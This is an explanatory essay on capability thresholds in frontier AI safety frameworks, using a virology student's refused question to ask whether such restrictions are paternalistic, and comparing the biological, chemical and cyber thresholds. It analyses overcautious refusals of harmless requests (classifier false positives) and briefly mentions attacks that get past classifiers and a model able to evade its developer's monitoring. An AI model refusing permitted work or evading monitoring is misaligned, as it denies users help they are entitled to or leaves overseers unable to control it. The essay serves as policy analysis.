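# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: whom they protect and how strong their evidence is

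## What is a capability threshold, and how does it restrict users?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards. The best-known thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons. Once a model could give real help to someone trying to make such a weapon, the developer promises to keep users from getting that help. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

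Twelve developers had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, lists those three together with Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. All twelve frameworks describe measures against misuse of a released model, but only nine contain capability thresholds.

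### Where the idea came from

The idea dates from 2023, when METR was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state in advance how much capability its current protections can handle, and stop scaling up when a model exceeds that level. In its example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for making a biological weapon, the developer would have to ensure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in the same month as METR's proposal.

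Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the principle most plainly: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the attraction was political, because people could support this without agreeing on when dangerous models would arrive. Those who expect them soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think they are decades away, or will never come, agree to little more than the cost of testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies each agreed to publish one.

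### From a threat model to a refused request

Suppose a virology graduate student runs the same routine measurement twice on a harmless laboratory strain and gets different results. She asks an AI model what might explain the difference, and the model declines to answer.

The decisions behind that refusal begin with a threat model, an account of a plausible way AI could lead to catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment describes one in which a model takes the place of an expert adviser on weapons production, so many more people could make and use a weapon. The person in this scenario has bad intentions and no deep expertise. The student may type similar requests, but she is otherwise unlike that person.

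The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to lead someone down them. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and Tracked Capability Levels. OpenAI has a High level, for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, for abilities that open a new route. A model at either level needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2).

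Most of the biological thresholds depend on *uplift*, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with what that person could do without it. The *baseline* for this comparison is the set of tools that the developer assumes the person would have anyway. The student might need a week to find her error with textbooks, a search engine and a supervisor, but only an afternoon with the model, and the time saved is her uplift. If the baseline already included last year's chatbot, the uplift might shrink to a few minutes. Developers have chosen older baselines. METR records that OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines stay fixed while models improve, a new model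 can cross a threshold even if it provides almost no uplift over the previous one.

Uplift is a matter of ability, and it takes more than ability to cause harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm along one route of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success causes. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all routes. Uplift to a would-be attacker raises P, and it may raise N too if more people come to think an attempt worthwhile. Uplift to the student raises neither, because she is not attacking anyone. The way the developer releases the model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor that equals 1 for ordinary public access, falls below 1 for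 restricted access, and can exceed 1 when anyone may download the weights. Limits on users are an attempt to push that factor down. How far down is hard to say, and for biology the paper sets no numerical threshold at all, because the evidence behind the other quantities is too thin.

Next the developer has to find out what the model can do. The ideal evaluation, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, would take determined people without relevant expertise, give one group the model and a control group everything except the model, and see who managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins for the difficult laboratory steps, but this is slow and expensive. More often they give the model sets of questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails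 them is probably not a useful adviser to a weapon-maker, but a model that passes may or may not be one. The results can also understate what a model can do, because it might do better with different prompts or tools, or overstate it, because the model may have memorised similar questions during training.

Developers therefore often have to make the *threshold determination* without a clear answer. A determination is the developer's decision that a model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or cannot be shown not to have reached it. This third outcome has mattered most in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic did so in May 2025. Anthropic (2026)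 later conceded that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so there is no longer a strong argument that the risk is low, though passing the tests is not a strong argument that it is high. In practice, the condition in the if-then commitment has therefore changed from "if the model can do this" to "if we cannot show that it can't". Developers sometimes make firmer determinations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

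Either kind of determination calls for safeguards, which are measures to prevent use of the dangerous ability. Some safeguards, such as protecting the weights from theft, are invisible to users, but others directly affect their conversations with the model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors for malicious use, and runs a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it flags. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

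The classifier flags the student's question because it resembles one that a weapon-maker might ask. The system may refuse to answer, or it may pass her question to a weaker model, as happens with some requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Or the developer may offer her *trusted access*, a programme that gives vetted users abilities withheld from the general public. She would then get her answer after showing who she is and what she works on. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its classifiers for such users.

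Her question was harmless, so blocking or redirecting it was a *false positive*. Better engineering can make false positives rarer but will have trouble eliminating them, because knowledge of biology is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. METR noted in 2023 that the abilities that help with biological weapons would probably arrive together with abilities of great value to medical research. Knowing how to work out why an experiment failed, for example, is useful to anyone who does experiments. The wording of a request often doesn't show how the person intends to use the answer.

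The student might also try a rival company's model. If it is just as capable and answers her at once, the refusal has delayed her by only a few minutes, and it would have delayed a malicious user no longer than that. This is the problem of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models and tools. Developers measure uplift against a baseline that may be years old, but marginal risk against whatever else is available now, so a model can give a great deal of uplift while adding very little marginal risk.

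### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Developers first published frameworks voluntarily, but laws are beginning to require them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, though each developer can choose its own thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require published frameworks. According to a summary by Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has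 not yet reached.

Some companies now keep a separate document for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach.

The frameworks remain imprecise despite their legal backing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the current median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks had become more complete by July 2026 but sometimes still lacked numerical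 thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic, the first company to adopt the if-then commitment, has since loosened it. In earlier versions of its policy, it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3 (February 24, 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, in force since July 2026, lists both side by side for each threshold.

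At CB-1, Anthropic's plan for itself is similar to the recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections, including the classifiers. The recommendation calls for every frontier developer to make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it. The plan and the recommendation differ more at CB-2. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as the current ones to more uses, while the recommendation calls for protections that would hold even against well-funded and expert teams. The student would notice Anthropic's plan more, because it applies safeguards to more kinds of biological work.

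Anthropic's main reason for the split is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, largely accept this, but they add that the old promise was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. In their reading, Anthropic has changed its starting point from demanding safeguards, which it could relax if others were lax, to more modest ones, which it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

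Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change, which affects how far to trust a determination. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. Version 3 weakens that incentive and requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic still writes the report, and in most cases no outsider has to review it.

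The student still has no answer about her measurements, and she has two questions for the developer. The first is whether the restriction protects her, as a seat-belt law protects a driver, or protects other people from someone else who might misuse the same ability. The second is whether the evidence that the model has reached the threshold is strong enough to justify refusing her request.

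## What would make a restriction paternalistic?

A refusal to answer the virology student could be like a seat-belt law, which protects the person it restricts, or like a speed limit, which protects other people on the road. She would see the same refusal either way, so the difference has to lie in the reason for it. Philosophers have developed fairly exact ways to sort such reasons, mostly with the law in mind, but much of their work also applies to AI models.

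### Harm to others and harm to oneself

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to keep him from harming others. Other people may warn him, reason with him or plead with him for his own physical or moral good, but they may not compel him. The principle does not cover children, and it leaves people free to do things that affect others who have given informed and voluntary consent. A definite risk of damage to someone else is enough to bring conduct within the reach of law or morality. Even then, whether society should interfere is open to discussion. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and society rightly allows it.

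Mill also considered people who give advice, which is close to what an AI model does. He concluded that if a person may do something, others must be free to advise him to do it. He was undecided only about those who make a living by promoting what society regards as an evil, such as gambling-house keepers. On this view, whether a model may help with an activity depends largely on whether the user may engage in it.

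Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) treats the word "harm" more carefully than Mill did, separating two meanings. A person can suffer a setback to her interests, such as an injury or a loss of money, and she can suffer a wrong, which is a violation of her rights. The harm principle covers only setbacks that are also wrongs. This excludes setbacks a person consents to, because under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody is wronged by what he consents to. Feinberg defines legal paternalism as the view that preventing harm to the actor himself is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, where "harm" means any setback, whether he consented or not.

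His example is the sale of a dangerous drug. Under the harm principle, the seller may sell it only to a buyer who has genuinely agreed to take the risk. A paternalist would forbid the sale even with that agreement. The drug does the same damage to the buyer's lungs whether or not he consents, and the two views disagree only about how much his consent counts.

### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, pointed out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really two. One is that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, which almost nobody disputes. The other is that a person's own good never does, and Dworkin thought this too absolute. He later wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an entry in which he gives three conditions. One party treats another paternalistically by doing something that

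- interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- does so without the other's consent, and
- has as its only reason the belief that it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote the other's good.

A chatbot's refusal does not obviously meet the condition about interference, since the company does not threaten or confine anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts withholding information as a clear case of interference when the person has a right to the information. It contrasts this with a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the inheritance. Users may likewise have no claim to a model's answers. But a refusal becomes a greater loss to people as models become an ordinary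 way of finding things out, and greater still if every developer refuses the same requests. Even someone who doubts that a refusal interferes with liberty can ask whose good it serves.

The consent condition raises a smaller puzzle, because users accept a company's terms before they start. Kalle Grill (2012) notes in the encyclopedia article *Paternalism* that people can give broad consent in advance, as when they hire a professional to manage their money, and that the manager is then not acting paternalistically. But the consent has to be genuine. Clicking "accept" on a long document, when the alternative is to go without the product, is weak evidence that a user wants the company to protect him from himself.

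### Hard paternalism, soft paternalism and moralism

Mill himself thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him even then.

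In Feinberg's version, which concerns consent, a man who is drunk and badly informed agrees to a dangerous proposal. Stopping him that night protects him from a choice that is not properly his own, and the same holds for choices made through immaturity or manipulation. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and knowing the facts, only a hard paternalist still has a reason to stop him. Feinberg defended soft paternalism as part of liberalism and complained that it was not really paternalism.

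Calling a restriction paternalistic does not show that it is wrong. Feinberg admitted that some sensible laws look like hard paternalism, such as those that require a prescription for certain drugs or reject a victim's consent as a defence to homicide. According to Grill, philosophers such as Richard Arneson and Peter de Marneffe consider the usual resistance to restraining voluntary choices extreme. Dworkin argued that rational people, aware of their own lapses, would agree to some restrictions as a kind of insurance, especially against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse. But he wanted the authorities to bear a heavy burden of proof and to choose the least restrictive alternative, even if it was expensive.

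Moralism differs from both kinds of paternalism because it forbids an act for being wrong in itself, even if the act hurts nobody. A developer would be moralistic if it blocked questions about editing human embryos because it thought such editing was an affront to nature. Feinberg suggests that a harsh penalty can reveal moralism presented as concern for a person's welfare. When one marijuana cigarette could bring up to thirty years in prison, the law could hardly have been meant to protect the smoker's health.

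### Limiting one group to protect another

A rule can be paternalistic even if it restricts someone other than the person it protects. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. He distinguishes this from ordinary cases of preventing harm to others, such as a ban on polluting the air, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people who live near a polluting factory can't avoid breathing the air. The cigarette maker can at least reply that nobody is complaining. Dworkin adds that impure paternalism may need a stronger justification than the pure kind, since the manufacturers lose some of their liberty and it isn't even for their own good.

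A restriction on selling poison can be paternalistic or not, depending on whom it is meant to protect. If the law limits what a shop may sell so that customers do not poison themselves, it is impure paternalism, at least where the customers know what they are buying. The same limit is not paternalism if it is meant to stop customers from poisoning their relatives, because the relatives have agreed to nothing and cannot protect themselves by declining to buy. Mill recognised that poisons have innocent and useful purposes, so a restriction aimed at murderers also burdens other customers, such as those who want to kill rats. That raises a question of fairness, but it does not make the restriction paternalistic, because it is not meant to benefit those customers.

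The student is in the same position if the developer refuses her in order to stop someone else from making a weapon. She may well feel that the developer is treating her like a child, but it isn't refusing her for her own good.

### Three tests

These distinctions yield three questions about any restriction. Whose injury is cited to justify it? Would the user's informed consent remove the reason for it? Would it still apply to a user whose conduct could not injure anyone else? The answers depend on the restriction's justification.

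| Ground of the rule | Whose injury? | Does informed consent remove the reason? | Does the reason cover a user who could injure nobody else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party harm | Other people's | No, because the user cannot consent for them | No |
| Soft paternalism | The user's | Yes | Yes, until the choice proves informed and voluntary |
| Hard paternalism | The user's | No, because the rule overrides it | Yes |
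| Moralism | Perhaps nobody's | No | Yes |

No single question settles whether a restriction is paternalistic. Knowing whether someone consented means little until one knows whose injury is at stake, because consent makes no difference when the justification is third-party harm or hard paternalism. But the answer to whose injury is at stake is easy to manipulate, since almost every injury to oneself also burdens other people. Dworkin describes a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle-helmet law because injured riders might become a charge on the public, reasoning he found very dubious. If society must punish adults for neglecting themselves, Mill preferred that it do so openly for their own sake. Feinberg accepts that self-harm can become a public matter, as when a defender of a besieged fort decides to kill himself and the others cannot hold out without him. But he thinks the burden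 on the public is ordinarily too small to justify much interference.

A rule may only incidentally restrict users who could injure nobody else, because the developer usually cannot tell who they are. Feinberg discusses a similar problem with food-safety laws, which also restrict the few shoppers who would happily buy impure food at a lower price. He does not call the laws paternalistic for that reason if their purpose is to protect the majority and exceptions would be too burdensome. The paternalistic reading becomes more plausible when the authorities could easily accommodate both groups and do not. For an AI model, then, the question is what the developer would do if it knew that a user endangered nobody else.

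### Four requests

Someone asks a model for help culturing a dangerous pathogen. If the developer refuses because the pathogen could infect or kill other people, it is refusing to prevent harm to third parties. Even if the user is willing to risk his own life, he cannot accept the risk on behalf of his neighbours. This applies to accidents as well as attacks, so the developer can have reason to refuse even a user with good intentions. If it knew that the user worked in a secure laboratory, where theft or escape was unlikely, it would have much less reason to refuse. If it still refused because the user might fall ill, the refusal would be paternalistic.

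Another user wants to make a gene therapy at home and try it on himself. If the treatment cannot spread, he is the only person it is likely to injure, and a refusal for his sake is paternalistic. A soft paternalist would make sure he understood that the treatment might be ineffective, harmful and impossible to reverse, and would then leave the decision to him. A hard paternalist would refuse even a geneticist who fully understood the risks. Dworkin's insurance argument offers some support for refusing, since the decision may be both dangerous and irreversible. But Feinberg cites the philosopher Tom Beauchamp's objection that this kind of paternalism would let the state restrain a volunteer who risks his life for medical research. The developer might instead refuse because the same instructions could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but that is a claim about harm to third parties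 and needs separate evidence.

A question about a lethal drug dose is harder to classify, because the wording does not show whom the answer might injure. The person asking could be a nurse, a novelist, someone planning a murder or someone thinking about suicide. A refusal protects a third party if the fear is murder, and the user if the fear is suicide. Soft paternalism has a strong case when the fear is suicide. Feinberg would restrain a normally calm man who tries to cut his own throat in a drug-induced frenzy, because the desire is not really his. Dworkin suggests an enforced waiting period, because people often decide on suicide when they are not thinking clearly. A model could likewise withhold the dose and direct the user towards help. But soft paternalism requires some way to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and a chatbot rarely has one. Its refusal therefore tends to last,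 and a nurse may find it as firm as a hard paternalist's.

In the last request, a user wants help with a risky experiment. The main danger is that she will infect herself, but the infection could spread. Her informed consent removes the soft paternalist's reason to stop her, but it doesn't change the risk to other people. The phrase "main danger" can mislead, because that risk may be greater than the risk to her. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of infecting herself and a one in a thousand chance of starting an outbreak that infects a thousand others. She is by far the most likely person to fall ill, yet the expected number of infections is 0.1 for her and 1 for everyone else. With those invented figures, harm to others could justify a restriction on its own. If the outbreak were a million times less likely, citing the risk to others would look like a pretext. Cases between these two raise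 the question of how remote a harm can be and still justify a restriction. If she could do the experiment where nothing could escape, only the danger to herself would remain.

### Ground, motive and effect

A developer has two reasons to refuse the risky experiment, and many rules have mixed reasons like this. Grill's example is the ban on drunk driving, which protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. If a rule were paternalistic only when the person's own good was the sole reason for it, even a weak reason about public safety would make any rule non-paternalistic. Some philosophers therefore apply the word to reasons rather than whole policies. This suits the safety frameworks well, because one can sort the reasons a developer gives and ask whether the danger to other people would support the restriction on its own. If it would, as it surely does for drunk driving, the paternalistic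 reason is redundant. Otherwise, the restriction depends on paternalism or on some other ground.

The reasons a developer gives for a restriction may also differ from the ones that led it to adopt the rule. Feinberg found the same problem with laws. Legislators may vote for a bill for many different reasons, some unknown to themselves, and the best justification may have occurred to none of them. So it helps to separate a restriction's ground (the reason the developer states) from its motive (what actually led the developer to adopt it) and its effect (what it does to users and everyone else). Whether the restriction is justified is a separate question, because a company can adopt a rule for a poor reason even when an excellent one supports it.

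Feinberg describes a factory whose workers need permission to go to the toilet. The workers understandably complain of paternalism, but the managers care about output, not the workers' good. An AI company that blocks questions about drug doses because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity is in much the same position. Its users may find the refusal patronising, but it doesn't meet Dworkin's motive condition for paternalism, because the company is protecting itself.

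Public documents are good evidence of a developer's reason for a restriction. A framework's wording can show whether the developer cites mass casualties, injury to the user or something else, although a vague phrase such as "severe harm" may not make clear who would be harmed. Documents can also show whether the rest of the policy fits the stated reason. If a developer worries only about third parties, one would expect it to make exceptions for users who pose little danger to others. Anthropic's policy does allow some exemptions from its classifiers.

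The same documents offer only clues about motive. A company publishes what its staff have agreed to say, and they may have had different reasons for agreeing. Outsiders can look at incentives. Williams and Freund, for example, argued that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. But an incentive to do something does not prove that anyone did it for that reason. Internal messages or testimony would be better evidence, but developers seldom publish either.

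Measuring a restriction's effect requires records of what happened after it came into force. A framework can state what a classifier is for, but not how many students it turned away or whether it stopped any attackers. Developers can count blocked requests and estimate how many were harmless, but it is much harder to find out what the blocked users meant to do or whether they got the answer elsewhere. A classifier built to prevent mass casualties might stop more home experimenters than terrorists because there are more home experimenters.

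## What harms do the biological, chemical and cyber thresholds name?

A developer's stated reason for a restriction should be taken from the framework it currently follows. For OpenAI, that framework takes some checking to identify because the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI wrote in a post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still working on a framework for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low. It continued to use the old thresholds, and in November it rated two new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, in a safety report that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

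The wording in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore still applies. For the other two companies, the texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published in April and covers Google DeepMind's models.

### How bad the harm has to be

Only OpenAI puts a general figure on the harm it is trying to prevent. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety measures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google refers to "severe"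 harm and, one step down, "significant" harm, but its glossary defines neither word.

A threshold's casualty figure does not show whose injuries count. OpenAI's definition refers to "people" and makes no exception for users, so if several thousand users each died in an experiment on themselves, the total would pass OpenAI's threshold even though nobody had hurt anyone else. Whom a threshold protects is clear only from the kind of event the developer has in mind.

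OpenAI gives some indication in the five criteria it uses to decide which abilities to track most closely. The risk must be

- *plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm;
- *measurable*: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- *severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as defined above;
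- *net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools and no frontier AI;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The first three criteria would fit dangers to users as well as dangers to others. The fourth fits users less well, because people already have many ways to injure themselves without AI, and OpenAI's explanation of it mentions a "threat actor". The fifth excludes most harms that build up slowly, such as those from a bad diet or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, because someone usually has time to step in. It does not exclude suicide, which is irremediable. Overall, the criteria fit attacks on other people better than harm to users, but one has to read the thresholds themselves to know which harms they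 cover.

### Known weapons and people with little training

All three developers have a threshold for models that help non-experts. OpenAI sets its High level for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that the novices would not have had this help otherwise, and "novice" covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI fears a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors".

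Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns similar people, such as those with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but it requires more of the model. The model must significantly help them both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold covers only help with creating a weapon. Under a literal reading, a model that could help someone make a weapon but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The difference may be small in practice, because the same knowledge is often useful for both steps.

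Google describes the attacker by resources instead of education. A model reaches its critical level for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, as in the formula from Anterola and colleagues. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The attack would clearly be severe, but the added expected harm is 900 deaths a year, and it is unclear which of the two "severe scale" describes. If it describes the attack, the model has reached the critical level, but if it describes the added harm, the answer depends on how much expected harm counts as severe, and Google has not published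 that number.

In April 2026 Google added the lower, tracked level. It covers the same attackers, but their attacks need only be able to cause "significant but not severe harm". Google applies its safeguards proportionately at this level, so it can restrict users to prevent smaller attacks than before.

By all three tests from the last section, these thresholds protect people other than the user. The injury cited is injury to the victims of an attack. The user's consent makes no difference, because a waiver accepting every possible risk to himself would not protect the people in the railway station, and none of the three companies makes its threshold depend on whether the user understands or accepts the danger. The last test concerns a user who could not injure anyone else. Google's definition of misuse risk excludes such a user if he is known to be harmless, since it covers only the risk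 that threat actors will use a model's critical abilities to cause harm. Google also treats small, private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones, which would make little sense if the people at risk were the users.

These thresholds suit biological weapons better than chemical ones. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so an attack that killed thousands would need a great deal of material or a very crowded place. A known chemical weapon seems even less likely to destabilise global systems. Either few such weapons meet Anthropic's standard or "catastrophic" has a looser sense in that row of its table. OpenAI accepts that biological threats are potentially worse, concentrates its testing on them, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A chemist may therefore face safeguards based on evidence about biology. The reason for the restriction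 is still harm to other people, but the evidence bears less directly on the chemist's work.

### New weapons and experts

The higher biological thresholds concern very different users. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI describes the harm as millions of deaths and serious disruption of public life, "with few available societal safeguards". That death toll is roughly a thousand times OpenAI's general minimum for severe harm.

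Anthropic assumes a team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Such a team would normally still need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists before it could design and deploy a new weapon. A model reaches CB-2 when it can take that specialist's place and the weapon could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The official death toll of COVID-19 is about seven million, so the two companies' thresholds describe harm on about the same scale.

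Google has no separate level for new weapons. Its one critical level for CBRN covers low to medium resourced actors, and it is unclear whether the team Anthropic describes would count as "medium". A model that helped only a few excellent laboratories make a new weapon could reach OpenAI's Critical level without clearly reaching any of Google's.

These thresholds are even less likely than the lower ones to be meant to protect the people using the model. OpenAI is surely not worried mainly about whether experts can look after themselves, and in its second test the model does the laboratory work alone. Consent is irrelevant too, since even a well-informed team cannot accept a pandemic on behalf of everyone else.

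The companies read each other's work, which makes their agreement a little less impressive. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria and that it takes advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google lists the Forum's technical reports and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the documents that inform its own. The similar wording therefore shows that the developers share a view of whom they are protecting, but it is weak evidence that each independently worked out how likely the attacks are.

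### Cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

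OpenAI has already acted on this wording. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the Critical test almost word for word and announces that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had met it. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet comply with stricter security requirements. It made a firmer determination in September.

Google has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches when it provides enough uplift "with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. Google names no attacker in the threshold, though it says elsewhere that such a model might interest well-resourced states. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to reduce some of the damage, so it does not recommend the most expensive security for the model's weights. Anthropic's table has two weapons thresholds but no comparable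 row for cyber. The rows after those two cover sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research.

Cyberattacks harm the people who own the attacked systems and the people who depend on them. At the Critical level, OpenAI describes a catastrophe caused by a lone actor who hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI is therefore a potential victim, but protecting itself is only part of its purpose. In the High row, it explains that a model able to evade OpenAI's monitoring could leave the company unable to track and reduce all the other risks.

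OpenAI describes the harm at the High level more vaguely, saying that automation might "upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by increasing the volume of existing kinds of attack. A change in that balance harms people only through the attacks that result. These usually hit one company or hospital at a time, and a great many of them could add up to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI does not give the calculation. The threshold clearly protects other people, but its connection to *severe* harm is much looser than it is for a pandemic.

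Consent also works differently in cybersecurity, because the owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. On the principle that nobody is wronged by what they consent to, these break-ins do not wrong the company. Users can likewise consent to attacks on machines they own. Many requests for help with an attack therefore endanger nobody, and a developer that cares only about third parties should want to allow them.

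A flaw in one person's copy of a popular program is usually in everybody's copy. The owner can consent to a test on his own machine, but that consent doesn't cover what he, or someone who steals his notes, may do with the result. In biology, no one can consent to a release of smallpox on behalf of a city, though a laboratory can agree to a test of its locks.

### Comparing the thresholds

The table below lists who the developer assumes will use the model, the harm the developer names, the scale of that harm, and the baseline for measuring uplift.

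| Threshold | Who uses the model | Injury named | Scale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Terrorist attacks with known weapons | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars (general definition) | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with equipment | Mass death and disruption of public life | Millions of deaths | None in the threshold; tools of 2021 in the "net new" criterion |
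| OpenAI, cyber, High | Malicious actors, not further described | A larger volume of existing cyberattacks | General definition, as above | As above |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A lone actor, or the model given only a goal | Hacked military, industrial or OpenAI systems | "Catastrophe", no separate figure | As above |
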